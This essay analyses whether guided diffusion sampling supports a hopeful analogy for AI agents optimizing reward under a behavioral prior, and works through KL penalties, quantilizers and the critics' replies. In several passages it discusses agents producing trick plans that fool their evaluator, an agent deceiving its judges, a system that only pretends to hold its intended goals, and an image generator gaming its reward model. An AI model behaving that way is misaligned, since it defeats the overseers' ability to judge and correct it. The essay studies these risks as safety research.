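# Where the analogy between guided image generation and value optimization under a behavioral prior breaks down

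## Guided image sampling and reward optimization under a behavioral prior

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. People can steer it strongly toward a label such as "goldfinch" and still get realistic pictures, because it has learned what ordinary images look like and its samples stay close to them. Some writers on AI risk infer that an agent steered just as strongly toward human values would still behave sensibly if a learned model of human behavior constrained it.

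Others reject the inference, and the dispute often concerns generated human faces. Either way, guided image sampling and reward optimization under a behavioral prior follow the same formula in their ideal forms. Both multiply the probability of each option by an exponential of its score.

### From noise to a picture

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of them, so *The geometry of diffusion guidance* (Dieleman, 2023) describes generating such an image as following a path through a space with 12,288 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like television static, and photographs fill only thin regions of it. A generative model is a probability distribution p(x) over pictures x that puts nearly all its weight on those regions.

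Diffusion models learn this distribution indirectly. Engineers take a clean picture, add noise at a random strength, and train a neural network to predict the clean picture from the noisy one. Noise destroys information, so the network cannot recover the clean picture exactly. The prediction with the smallest average error is the mean of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one. Under heavy noise, that mean is a blur close to the average of the whole training set, while under light noise it is close to the original picture.

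The same prediction yields the score, which is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the picture's numbers. One can think of the score as an arrow at every point in the space, showing which small change would raise the picture's probability fastest. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, give the conversion. If D(x; σ) is the network's prediction for a noisy picture x at noise level σ, then

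score(x; σ) ≈ (D(x; σ) − x) / σ²

so the arrow points from the noisy picture toward the predicted clean one. Multiplying p(x) by a constant leaves the score unchanged, since the logarithm turns the constant into an added term with no gradient. This is convenient, because nobody then has to compute the sum over all possible pictures that would normalize the distribution.

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise, takes a small step along the arrow, computes a new prediction at the new point, and repeats until the noise is gone. The steps have to be small because each arrow is accurate only near its own point. Two standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, differ in that only DDPM adds a little fresh noise after every step. Without steering, they produce the same distribution of pictures.

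### Steering toward a label

A user who asks for a goldfinch wants samples from p(x|y), the distribution of pictures given the label y. By Bayes' rule p(x|y) is proportional to p(x)·p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label when it receives the picture. Taking logarithms and then gradients turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

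The diffusion model supplies ∇ log p(x) and the classifier supplies ∇ log p(y|x). Classifier guidance adds these two arrows at every step, after multiplying the classifier's arrow by a number γ, the guidance weight. Dieleman (2022), in *Guidance*, undoes the gradient and the logarithm to show which distribution the combined arrow belongs to:

p(x)·p(y|x)^γ, up to normalization

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditioning on the label. Larger values favor pictures that the classifier labels with more confidence. Suppose two pictures are equally probable under p(x), and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 for "goldfinch". The sampler should produce the first picture twice as often as the second at γ = 1, and 1,024 times as often at γ = 10. The exponent applies only to the label term, so the factor p(x) is the same for every γ, and a picture with zero probability under the model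 of ordinary images stays at zero.

A separate classifier has to classify noisy, half-finished pictures, so engineers usually train one specially for the purpose. Most of what is in a picture has no bearing on the label, so the classifier's gradient can point in directions that raise the probability of "goldfinch" without making the picture look more like one. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) describes another problem. Classifiers often reach near-certainty while the picture is still mostly noise. Their gradient then shrinks to almost nothing, so the remaining steps get almost no guidance.

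Classifier-free guidance, the method that most modern text-to-image systems use, does without the extra classifier. Engineers train one diffusion model on labeled pictures and withhold the label some of the time, typically in 10 to 20% of cases, so that the same network can supply both ∇ log p(x|y) and ∇ log p(x). Bayes' rule, read in the other direction, makes the difference between these two arrows equal to ∇ log p(y|x). Substituting that into the recipe for classifier guidance gives the combined arrow

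(1 − γ)·∇ log p(x) + γ·∇ log p(x|y)

With γ = 0 the sampler does not use the label, with γ = 1 it uses the plain conditional model, and with γ above 1 it extrapolates past the conditional prediction, away from the unconditional one. The target distribution is still p(x)·p(y|x)^γ. Dieleman reports that this version works much better than a separate classifier, because a classifier built from a generative model cannot rely on shortcuts that leave out most of the image. The gain comes with a loss of diversity, since strongly guided samples resemble one another.

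### Rewards, behavioral priors and the KL penalty

An agent is a system that chooses actions. Its policy, written π, is the probability distribution from which it chooses in a given situation. A reward r(x) is a number that an evaluator assigns to each option x. The evaluator may be a human judge or a separate network trained to predict human judgments.

A behavioral prior is a learned distribution over what people, or some other trusted source, would do or write next. A familiar example is a language model trained only on human text, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a passage. When engineers then train the model for reward, they measure how far the agent departs from this starting distribution, which is called the base policy and written base(x) below.

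Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that when a language model is trained for reward alone, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spreads it over several texts if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because any probability left on a lower-scoring text reduces the average. They list translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation among the tasks in which researchers have seen models lose fluency and variety in this way.

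The usual remedy is to charge the agent for leaving the base policy. The charge depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖base) = Σ π(x)·log( π(x) / base(x) )

This is the average, over what the agent actually does, of the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability and the base policy's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An agent that always takes an option which the base policy takes half the time has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the base policy takes the option once in 10,000 times, always taking it comes to about 9.2 nats, and if the base policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite. The agent's training objective then becomes

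J(π) = Σ π(x)·r(x) − β·KL(π‖base)

where β is the KL penalty, the price per nat in units of reward.

For a single choice, the best policy under this objective follows in three lines. Define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by an exponential of the reward and renormalizing:

tilted(x) = base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ base(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

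r(x) = β·log( tilted(x) / base(x) ) + β·log Z

Put this expression into J(π). The base policy cancels, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖tilted)

The term β·log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tilted distribution is therefore the only policy that maximizes the objective.

Korbak and colleagues read this result as Bayesian inference, in which the base policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They conclude that the penalty, rather than the pursuit of reward, accounts for most of the method's success, because maximizing reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while other methods that minimize a divergence but are not reinforcement learning work well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on the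 safety of predictive systems, restates the result and adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update of the prior.

### One formula for both

Let the reward be the logarithm of the classifier's probability, r(x) = log p(y|x), and let β = 1/γ. Then exp(r(x)/β) equals p(y|x)^γ, and with p(x) as the base distribution, the agent's optimum becomes p(x)·p(y|x)^γ, the target of guided image sampling. The guidance weight γ is the reciprocal of the KL penalty β, so doubling the weight on "goldfinch" is the same as halving the penalty for departing from ordinary pictures.

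The match also holds without labels. Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026), in *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, write the general target of guidance as p(x)·exp(−λE(x)), where E is any function that gives low values to desirable pictures. Replacing −λE(x) with r(x)/β gives the agent's formula. The translation also works in reverse. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the renormalized distribution unchanged, so one can shift any reward that has an upper limit until its maximum is zero, then treat it as the log-probability of some event.

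The algebra also doesn't require x to be a single act. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for a whole trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's actions and the world's responses. But unlike in image generation, tilting a trajectory reweights the world's responses as well as the actions, and the agent chooses only the actions. The formula is therefore exact only when the responses are predictable, and is otherwise an idealization.

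In this example, an agent has three options. The table gives each option's probability under the tilted distribution at two penalty settings.

| Option | Base probability | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 75.9% | 23.4% |
| Less common | 0.0999 | 1 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| Rare | 0.0001 | 5 | 1.3% | 57.3% |

At β = 1, the rare option's probability grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, before renormalization. The base policy would take this option only once in 10,000 times, so its probability after renormalization is still only about 1.3%. It overtakes the common option when β falls to about 0.55. Halving β to 0.5 squares the factor to roughly 22,000, which makes the rare option the most likely of the three, at about 57%. At β = 0.25 it has more than 99.9% of the probability. The divergence from the base policy rises from 0.12 nats at β = 1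 to 4.8 nats at β = 0.5.

The same numbers apply to an image generator. Suppose a classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9 for the rare picture, about 0.016 for the less common one and about 0.006 for the common one. The differences in log-probability then match the reward differences above, and raising the guidance weight from 1 to 2 produces the same two columns. Image generators often use weights higher than 2.

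Whether such a shift is welcome depends on the rare option. In image generation, it may be a perfect goldfinch of a kind seldom photographed, or a patch of texture that the classifier happens to score highly. In the agent's case, it may be an unusually wise action or a trick that fools the evaluator. The derivation holds equally for all four because it takes r(x) as given, whether or not r(x) measures what the designers want. Support for the analogy therefore has to come from further facts about images and behavior, namely which options score highest and how much probability the prior assigns them.

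### How real samplers depart from the formula

Guided image samplers do not draw from p(x)·p(y|x)^γ. To do so exactly, a sampler would need, at each noise level, the score of the distribution obtained by tilting first and then adding noise. Guidance instead combines the scores of distributions that already contain noise, so it tilts after adding noise, and the two orders give different results at every noise level above zero. Karras and colleagues write that the samples "are blindly pushed towards higher values of the implied density" at each level.

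The error can be large even when the score is exact everywhere. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved a case in which the conditional and unconditional distributions are one-dimensional bell curves with mean zero and variances of 1 and 2, respectively. The tilted distribution has variance 2/(γ + 1), which is 0.33 at a guidance weight of γ = 5. At that weight, guided DDPM produces a variance of about 0.22 and guided DDIM about 0.06. Both samplers are therefore narrower than the tilted distribution, and their variances differ by a factor of more than three, even though the two samplers produce the same distribution without guidance.

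*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the formula prescribes no change. Two classes of data occupy separate intervals, so a perfect classifier outputs only 1 or 0. Raising either value to a higher power leaves it unchanged, so the tilted distribution is the same for every weight of 1 or more. Guided samples nevertheless concentrate near the end of the chosen interval farthest from the other class, and do so more strongly as the weight grows, even though the classifier gives every point in the class the same score.

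In the setting of the same paper, a strongly guided path first moves outside the data, into regions the model has hardly learned, and then returns. The paper also proves, by constructing examples, that for any nonzero error in the score, however small, a large enough guidance weight can leave the sample outside the data. This fits the common experience that pictures improve as the weight rises and then, past some point, start to get worse.

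These proofs concern toy distributions and may not hold for large models. The newest theory partly addresses this concern. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) model the conditional distribution as a cluster of bell curves and the unconditional one as a single bell curve of the same width, because unconditional image models are much cruder than conditional ones in practice. They derive the guided distribution exactly for this case. Guidance exaggerates the features that set each cluster apart and concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would produce from a starting canvas of all zeros. This concentration has a limit, however large the guidance weight.

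They then looked for both effects in image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B. They used prompts whose unguided samples split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, the version that matched the predicted picture became more common, but some samples still showed the other version even at high weights. The agreement is encouraging, although the theory assumes that the unconditional curve is no wider than the others, which they call unrealistic, and that the network has learned the arrows perfectly.

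The departure also occurs with classifier guidance and with discrete data. *REPA-G* (2026), which steers generators with visual features instead of labels, notes that classifier guidance does not generally sample from the tilted distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a mismatch at every positive guidance strength in a worked example with discrete data, where the generator fills in masked symbols instead of removing noise. Exact methods exist, as Razafindralambo and colleagues mention, but they are more complex.

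Guidance improves images even though it misses its target. Karras and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to guidance correcting the model's own errors. Training penalizes a diffusion model heavily for missing any part of the data, so the model spreads its probability too widely and, without guidance, generates a fair number of broken images. The unconditional model has a harder task and spreads its probability even more widely. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, one of their generators scores 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without. The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions therefore points toward the well-learned core of the data as well as toward the label. To separate the two effects, they guided a good model with a smaller, less trained version of itself and gave both the same label. Image quality improved markedly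 without any extra push toward the label.

Guided image generation and the agent's objective share a formula that tilts a prior toward a score. But a good part of what makes guided images look good is a separate correction toward the region the prior has learned best, and nothing in the agent's reward term corresponds to it. The realism of a heavily guided image of a goldfinch is therefore weaker evidence about tilted distributions, and so about agents, than it seems. It shows that a particular sampler works, and in the cases that theorists have solved, that sampler does not simply seek the options with the highest score.

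For the agent, too, the tilted distribution is an ideal that training may not reach. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from reaching it, and they warn that a given network may be unable to represent the target. They also concede that their Bayesian account does not explain why reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as other researchers had observed. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

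Dieleman works out a further gap in *Guidance* for models that generate text one token at a time. Tilting and renormalizing the distribution at each token does not give the same distribution as tilting over finished texts. The normalizing factor at each step depends on the text so far, so the product of these factors is not the single constant Z.

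## The case that the analogy holds

The argument that a steered agent will behave as well as a steered image generator began with pictures of human faces. It needs premises about what networks learn from examples and how samplers use a score, as well as the shared formula.

### Learned faces have noses

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile. He imagined removing one human value and considered what future would be best by the remaining ones. Without boredom, for example, it might be a single perfect moment repeated endlessly. If one omission can do that much damage, an AI with values close to ours could still create a future people would find worthless.

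In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace replied that human faces are fragile by the same reasoning, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet networks trained on photographs of faces do not leave out the nose. Grace included eight portraits from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that generates faces of imaginary people, without picking the best. Almost none of the site's faces have obvious anatomical errors. She had once seen a face made of neon green goo, but guessed that engineers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

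She argues that a network fitted to a large number of examples is more likely to get many features slightly wrong than to drop one entirely. By contrast, a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person listing human values from memory may forget boredom. Yudkowsky's thought experiment sets one component to zero, so we can learn little from it about small errors spread over all of them.

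The AI Impacts essay uses d for the distance between human goals and the goals an AI acquires in training, and treats the size of d as an open quantitative question. Grace doubts that d has to be zero, because people's values already differ, and even one person might reach different values after reflection depending on how the reflection happened to go. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than a future shaped by other people's values.

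She also gives reasons to expect a small d. If people learn their values largely from examples, as networks do, then training errors should be about as large as the differences between people, and more data should shrink those errors. She could not think of a slight error that would clearly be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or value satisfaction a little more relative to joy, and neither sounds like a disaster. But she makes a large exception for the possibility that training produces a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended goals. In that case, d could be almost anything.

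The faces on the website are good evidence that a network can learn a concept too complicated for anyone to write down, but weaker evidence about steering, because they are random samples from what the network has learned and nobody is pushing them toward a higher score. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the most facelike image possible would not look much like a human face. Defenders of the analogy answered that modern image generators do not search for that image, even when someone steers them.

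### Drawing a plan instead of maximizing a score

DeepDream, an older technique that Google engineers released in 2015, does come close to what Soares had in mind. It changes a picture step by step to strengthen an image classifier's response. Eyes and animal faces appear all over the picture, which looks less like a photograph the longer the process runs. A classifier can learn to separate goldfinches from robins without learning which arrangements of pixels could be a photograph, so the pictures it scores highest may be unlike anything in its training data.

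A diffusion model supplies the missing information by drawing from the realistic pictures that fit the label, and a picture gains little from being an extreme example of its kind. Defenders of the analogy add that "the most facelike image" is unremarkable if it means the most typical one. A face generator produces an ordinary human face when given a string of zeros, its single most probable random input.

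Defenders then extend the argument to agents. Engineers could train a diffusion model on trajectories instead of pictures, to turn noise into a plausible sequence of actions and consequences. An evaluator would estimate how good each trajectory is, and guidance would steer the sampling toward the good ones. Such a planner would sample from realistic plans that have good outcomes, rather than search all possible plans for the one with the highest score. Researchers have built planners of this kind.

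Defenders of the analogy argue that more computing power does not turn sampling into maximizing. Engineers can use it to run more sampling steps, which bring the sample closer to the intended distribution, or to build a larger generator or a more accurate evaluator, which improves the distribution itself. None of these changes the guidance weight γ, which the engineers set. Setting γ too high can produce garbage, but defenders attribute this to a poor choice of setting rather than to increased capability.

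Suppose that honest, effective plans make up 10% of the prior, and the evaluator gives each a 0.99 probability of being good. A trick plan that only looks good has a prior probability of one in a billion, and the evaluator gives it 0.999999. All other plans get zero. A maximizer always picks the trick because it scores highest. A sampler with γ = 1 picks it about once in 100 million draws, and even with γ = 1,000, only about once in 4,300. The trick stays rare because the honest plans already score close to the maximum of 1, so it can't score much higher than they do.

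The result depends on that assumption. Suppose instead that the task is hard, and the evaluator gives honest plans only 0.01 but the trick 0.99. At γ = 1, the sampler still picks the trick only about once in a million draws. At γ = 10, guidance multiplies the trick's odds against an honest plan by 99 to the tenth power, roughly 10²⁰, and the sampler picks it practically every time. The defenders' case is therefore strongest when ordinary good plans already satisfy the evaluator and the guidance weight is moderate.

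Defenders also expect the failures of excessive guidance to be fairly harmless. An image generator with too high a guidance weight produces a grotesque picture. The corresponding failure in a planner is an unrealistic plan, and an agent that tried to follow it would accomplish nothing because its steps would not lead to the predicted results. Defenders worry more about a realistic plan for a bad outcome, which they compare to a lifelike picture of a corpse in response to a request for a happy child. They blame that failure on a weak evaluator or poorly chosen settings, so their main remedy is a better evaluator.

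The first half of this fits what theorists have proved about images, where a large enough guidance weight can push the sample outside the data. But unlike a bad picture, a bad plan can do damage. A plan may be realistic for nine steps and impossible at the tenth, and by then the agent has taken nine real actions. If the plan was to move a company's records to a new system, the agent may already have deleted the old copies. Unrealistic plans are harmless only if something detects them before the agent acts, for instance by running each plan in a simulation.

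### An evaluator that improves with the generator

The face website uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design than the diffusion model. In a GAN, a generator network makes pictures and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Engineers train the two together, so each improvement in one exposes weaknesses in the other. If they stop training the discriminator but keep training the generator, the generator eventually learns to exploit some defect in the discriminator. Critics see this as a warning about any agent that trains against a fixed evaluator.

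Defenders reply that as a planner starts to produce new kinds of plans, engineers can have people or better models judge examples and retrain the evaluator on the results. A planner can also generate and test far more plans in simulation than it carries out, which gives engineers time to find mistakes.

Another advantage of classifier guidance in diffusion models is that the classifier's score is used only during sampling, so the generator isn't trained to fool the classifier. In contrast, a reinforcement learning agent learns from its evaluator's scores, including the mistakenly high ones. Guided sampling can still produce images that the classifier wrongly scores highly, because it follows the classifier's gradient.

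Defenders of the analogy have another reason for optimism in the history of image models. Networks could recognize objects very accurately years before any network could generate realistic pictures of them. If plans are like images in this respect, judging a plan is easier than producing one, and good evaluators should exist before highly capable planners do. Much of safety would then consist of recognizing bad plans, a task that suits networks well.

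How far this carries over depends on how well people can judge the outputs. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a goldfinch, so image labels are easy to get and mostly right. Retraining an evaluator of plans requires someone to know which of the new plans were good. If the planner's best plans are too complicated for people to judge, the retrained evaluator will learn the judges' mistakes along with their knowledge.

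### What a prior can guarantee

So far the argument has relied on good evaluators. Some limits hold however bad the evaluator is, because they come from the prior alone.

The simplest guarantee concerns actions that the base policy never takes. Taking one would make the KL divergence infinite, so an agent with a finite KL budget never does, and no finite reward can offset the penalty. The guarantee covers very little in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability. The probability is exactly zero only where engineers make it so, for example by removing all tokens below some threshold.

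Most harmful actions are rare under the base policy rather than impossible, and for these a guarantee needs a cap on how far the agent can multiply an action's probability. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she proposed in 2016, has such a cap. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score and keeps the best-scoring ones until they add up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy:

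quantilized(x) = base(x)/q for actions in the top fraction, and 0 for all others

If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only as much of its probability as it needs to reach q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(x) be the expected harm from action x, which may be zero but never negative. It follows that

Σ quantilized(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q)·Σ base(x)·c(x)

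so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's.

Suppose q = 0.01 and one in a million of the base policy's actions is catastrophic. An engineer could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the base policy, ranking them by score and picking one of the top ten at random. The 1,000 draws contain 0.001 catastrophic actions on average. In the worst case, the evaluator scores every catastrophic action highly enough to put it in the top ten. The chance of picking one is then 0.001 divided by 10, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the base rate, the maximum the bound allows for any evaluator.

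The three-option example from the previous section shows how a quantilizer differs from a KL penalty. The base policy took the rare option, with a reward of 5, once in 10,000 times, and the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 took it about 57% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it 1% of the time and the less common option 99% of the time. Raising the rare option's reward from 5 to 500 would make the tilted distribution choose it almost always, but would leave the quantilizer unchanged because it uses only the ranking of the rewards. The KL penalty itself sets no cap of this kind, though how much a given KL budget permits is a separate question.

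If the reward of 5 is real, this caution leaves the quantilizer with an average reward of only about 1.04, compared with about 3.06 for the tilted distribution. But no other policy with the same guarantee can average more than the quantilizer. Designers who do not know which action is harmful must allow for the possibility that a single action causes all the harm, so they must cap every action's probability at 1/q times its base probability. The quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under that cap because it fills the best action up to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

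The planner that draws realistic plans given a good outcome has a similar guarantee. By Bayes' rule,

p(x|good) = p(x)·p(good|x) / p(good) ≤ p(x) / p(good)

since p(good|x) cannot exceed 1. The average probability of a good outcome under the prior, p(good), takes the place of q. If the evaluator gives the prior's plans an average probability of 0.1, conditioning on a good outcome makes no plan more than ten times as likely, even if the evaluator is wrong about which plans are good. This is the best formal support for the claim that a prior keeps a steered planner sane. It applies at a guidance weight of 1 and becomes weaker as the weight rises. It also requires exact sampling, which, as we have seen, guided diffusion does not deliver.

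### What the guarantees assume

These bounds compare the agent with its base policy, so they are reassuring only to the extent that the base policy is safe. That policy is the learned model that engineers actually use, including any mistakes it makes about people. Even a perfect model of people would give some probability to dangerous actions. For example, a person might build an AI that maximizes a score without restraint, and an evaluator might rate that action highly. If the base policy does this once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it once in 100.

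The bound also applies to a single draw, and it assumes that an action does the same harm whether the base policy or the quantilizer takes it. It covers a whole plan if the draw selects one, but if the agent quantilizes again at every step, each step has its own factor of 1/q.

Harm must also be rare enough that its base rate remains small when multiplied by 1/q. At q = 0.01, if one in 100 base actions is catastrophic, the bound allows a catastrophe every time. A larger q is safer but reduces performance. With q = 0.01, the typical action scores higher than about 99.5% of what the base policy would do, which may be enough for a task that skilled people already do well. An agent meant to find something people would think of once in a million attempts needs a q of about one in a million. To keep its risk of catastrophe below one in 1,000, the base rate would have to be below one in a billion,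 and nobody could confirm such a rate by watching people at work.

Defenders of the diffusion planner suggest making it more capable by training the generator on simulated trajectories from a learned model of the world, so that it can produce plans no person would think of. But a prior trained on human behavior gives low probability to many harmful actions because people avoid them, whereas a prior trained on simulated trajectories does so only if the actions are physically unlikely or the simulated agents avoid them. The formula for the bound stays the same, but the base rate of harm it depends on could be much higher.

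## The case that the analogy fails

Nate Soares objects to Grace's portraits because people would use a model of human values to find outcomes that score highly. For him, the test is therefore the picture that scores highest as a face, not a picture of a typical face.

A face generator turns random noise into a picture, while a model of human values turns an outcome into a number that an agent uses to choose. Critics of the analogy illustrate this difference with essays. The most probable essay under a language model may be a single word or, after correcting for length, the same word over and over. Even a typical essay is little use to someone who wants an excellent one. That person needs a judge whose scores stay accurate on essays better than any it has seen. Defenders would again draw from realistic essays that the judge scores highly, but that leaves open how much the writer can rely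 on those scores to move away from ordinary essays before the scores become inaccurate.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the general form of this worry, known as extremal Goodhart. Suppose a slightly wrong measure of value tracks true value well among the options people normally consider. An extreme search covers a much larger space, and in most of it the measure may be unrelated to true value. The option that scores highest on the measure would then be worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because someone would still have to show when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument also applies to two people whose values differ slightly, so anyone who accepts it in full should fear most other people's idea of a perfect world.

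A behavioral prior narrows an agent's search to things people might plausibly do. Within that range, a measure that works for ordinary options should mostly keep working. Critics can accept this and still object to the prior's drawbacks.

### The price of an unusual option

According to one critic, a prior helps by trading quality for typicality. This sacrifices little quality when generating faces, because faces are common in photographs, but a lot when seeking outcomes better than any that people have yet achieved, because the prior gives very little probability to the plans that lead to them.

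The tilted distribution puts a number on this. An unusual option becomes as likely as an ordinary one only when its reward is higher by

β·log( base(ordinary) / base(unusual) )

Suppose one in ten pictures in a general collection shows a face. For faces to become as likely as all the other pictures combined, they need a reward advantage of β·log 9, or about 2.2β. A plan that people would produce once in a billion attempts needs an advantage of about 20.7β to become as likely as all the alternatives combined.

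An engineer can reduce this penalty by lowering β, which amounts to raising the guidance weight. But that also reduces the penalty on every other unusual option. Suppose the base probability is one in a billion for a brilliant plan and one in 100 million for a trick that fools the evaluator. If the evaluator gives both the same score, the trick is ten times as likely as the plan at every value of β. If the evaluator slightly prefers the trick, lowering β increases the trick's advantage. A prior protects against tricks this rare only if people come up with them less often than brilliant plans.

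The same critic expects most good futures to look strange from today's perspective. He adds that an agent with an imperfect model of the world cannot apply the restraint to outcomes alone. In practice the restraint applies to plans, so the agent can't do anything very different from what people have already done. Someone who wants powerful AI to make only modest changes might count this as an advantage.

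Defenders answer that people plan unprecedented things without much difficulty. They have a point, because a plan can be improbable even when every step is ordinary. If a plan has 20 steps and a person would take each one half the time, its probability is about one in a million. The typicality argument is therefore strongest where success depends on a step that people hardly ever take. Training on simulated trajectories could supply such steps, but with the weaker protection described earlier.

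### A diffusion model that has never seen a face

The critic used his argument to predict what would happen if someone trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then used a classifier to guide it toward faces. He expected that good faces would be very fiddly or impossible to get, and that the results would tend to be weird and nightmarish.

Nobody appears to have published this exact experiment. Cywiński, Deja and colleagues (2024) came close in *GUIDE*, while studying how to stop a classifier from forgetting old classes as it learns new ones. They trained a diffusion model only on pictures of goldfish and tiger sharks, then guided it with a classifier that covered all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classifier pushed with equal strength toward one of the two fish and toward something missing from the diffusion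 model's training data, such as a baguette.

The samples were still goldfish and sharks, but they had features of the unfamiliar class. Some were oblong like a baguette, and others had hay or snow in the background. In the full method, the generator receives the label of a class it knows, while the classifier guides it only toward new classes. Guiding a fish toward "snowmobile" put the fish on snow. These images were also useful as training examples of the old classes. On 100 ImageNet classes learned in five stages, a classifier trained on them ended with an average accuracy of 39%, compared with 24% for one trained on unguided samples.

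This outcome is milder than the one the critic described. The prior kept the pictures recognizable but did not produce the unfamiliar object. The result only weakly supports his prediction, because the first experiment also pushed toward fish, and the full method had the generator draw a class it was trained on. Two kinds of fish are also a much narrower training set than every image without a face, which would still include hands, skin and fur. If agents fail in a similar way, people could easily mistake the failure for success, because an agent asked for something outside its prior might produce a familiar plan with a few features that the evaluator associates with the unfamiliar goal.

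A more recent result favors the defenders. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model trained on pictures of bedrooms to reconstruct damaged pictures of human faces. It often did nearly as well as a model trained on faces when the damaged picture still contained plenty of information, such as many intact pixels, but it failed in other conditions. They attribute its success partly to different kinds of natural images sharing much of their local structure, such as how neighboring pixels vary together.

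So a prior trained without faces can still allow them. But in this experiment the intact pixels supplied most of the face, and the model only had to fill in the rest. A label chosen from a list of 1,000 carries about ten bits of information, far less than hundreds of intact pixels. A classifier's gradient adds whatever the classifier has learned about faces, which may be only what distinguishes them from other things. For an agent, detailed instructions would play the role of the intact pixels. They could take the agent well outside its prior, but whoever wrote them would already have to know most of the plan.

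### Mistakes that nobody notices

Another critic agrees that networks can learn complicated concepts but says this was never the main worry. He thinks the portraits show only that a network does well on the task it was trained and tested on. He would not connect the face model to a very powerful optimizer and trust its concept of a face, because the model could be wrong in ways that don't show in ordinary samples.

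People also judge actions less reliably than pictures. If an agent's task is to keep a diamond in a room, the room can look the same to every observer whether or not the diamond is there. An agent that deceives its judges makes this worse, but even an honest agent may produce results that nobody can check.

An agent's error can also do more harm than a bad image. Suppose a website that generates faces produces one monstrous picture in a million. A visitor who sees it reloads the page, and the engineers can use the example to improve the model. An agent with the same error rate that makes a million decisions a day will make about 365 bad ones in a year, and one of them may be impossible to undo. A low average error rate does not limit the total harm if there is no limit on the harm a single error can do.

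This last point is about consequences, so a better image generator would not answer it. It has less force for agents whose actions are reversible or whose work people check before it takes effect. The defenders' proposal to test plans in simulation brings agents closer to that situation to the extent that the simulation includes whatever would go wrong.

### Evaluators under pressure

Image guidance has some drawbacks even in normal use. It reduces the diversity of the images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, compare this loss to lowering a language model's temperature, which makes the model favor its most likely outputs. High guidance weights also cause oversaturation, with garish colors and harsh contrast.

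Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, trace oversaturation to the range of the pixel values. Training images have values between −1 and 1, but strong guidance pushes the predicted clean image outside this range. The sampler feeds each prediction into the next step, so the network soon receives inputs unlike its training data. Pulling the extreme values back at every step allows much higher guidance weights. Because oversaturation is partly a fault of the sampling procedure, it is poor evidence that image evaluators have mistaken preferences.

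Fine-tuning gives clearer evidence because the generator itself learns from the evaluator's scores. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues used several automatic evaluators to train an image generator without a KL penalty. One evaluator, a model that answers questions about pictures, checked whether an image showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to write something resembling that number on the image, which fooled the evaluator even though the count was still wrong. With other rewards, long training destroyed the recognizable content of the images.

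A prior helps in such cases. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a newer kind of image generator with and without a KL penalty. Without the penalty, image quality fell on some tasks and diversity collapsed on another. With a suitable penalty, the generator reached similar rewards and kept its image quality, although training took longer. These results are good evidence for the defenders' claim that a prior can preserve things the evaluator does not measure.

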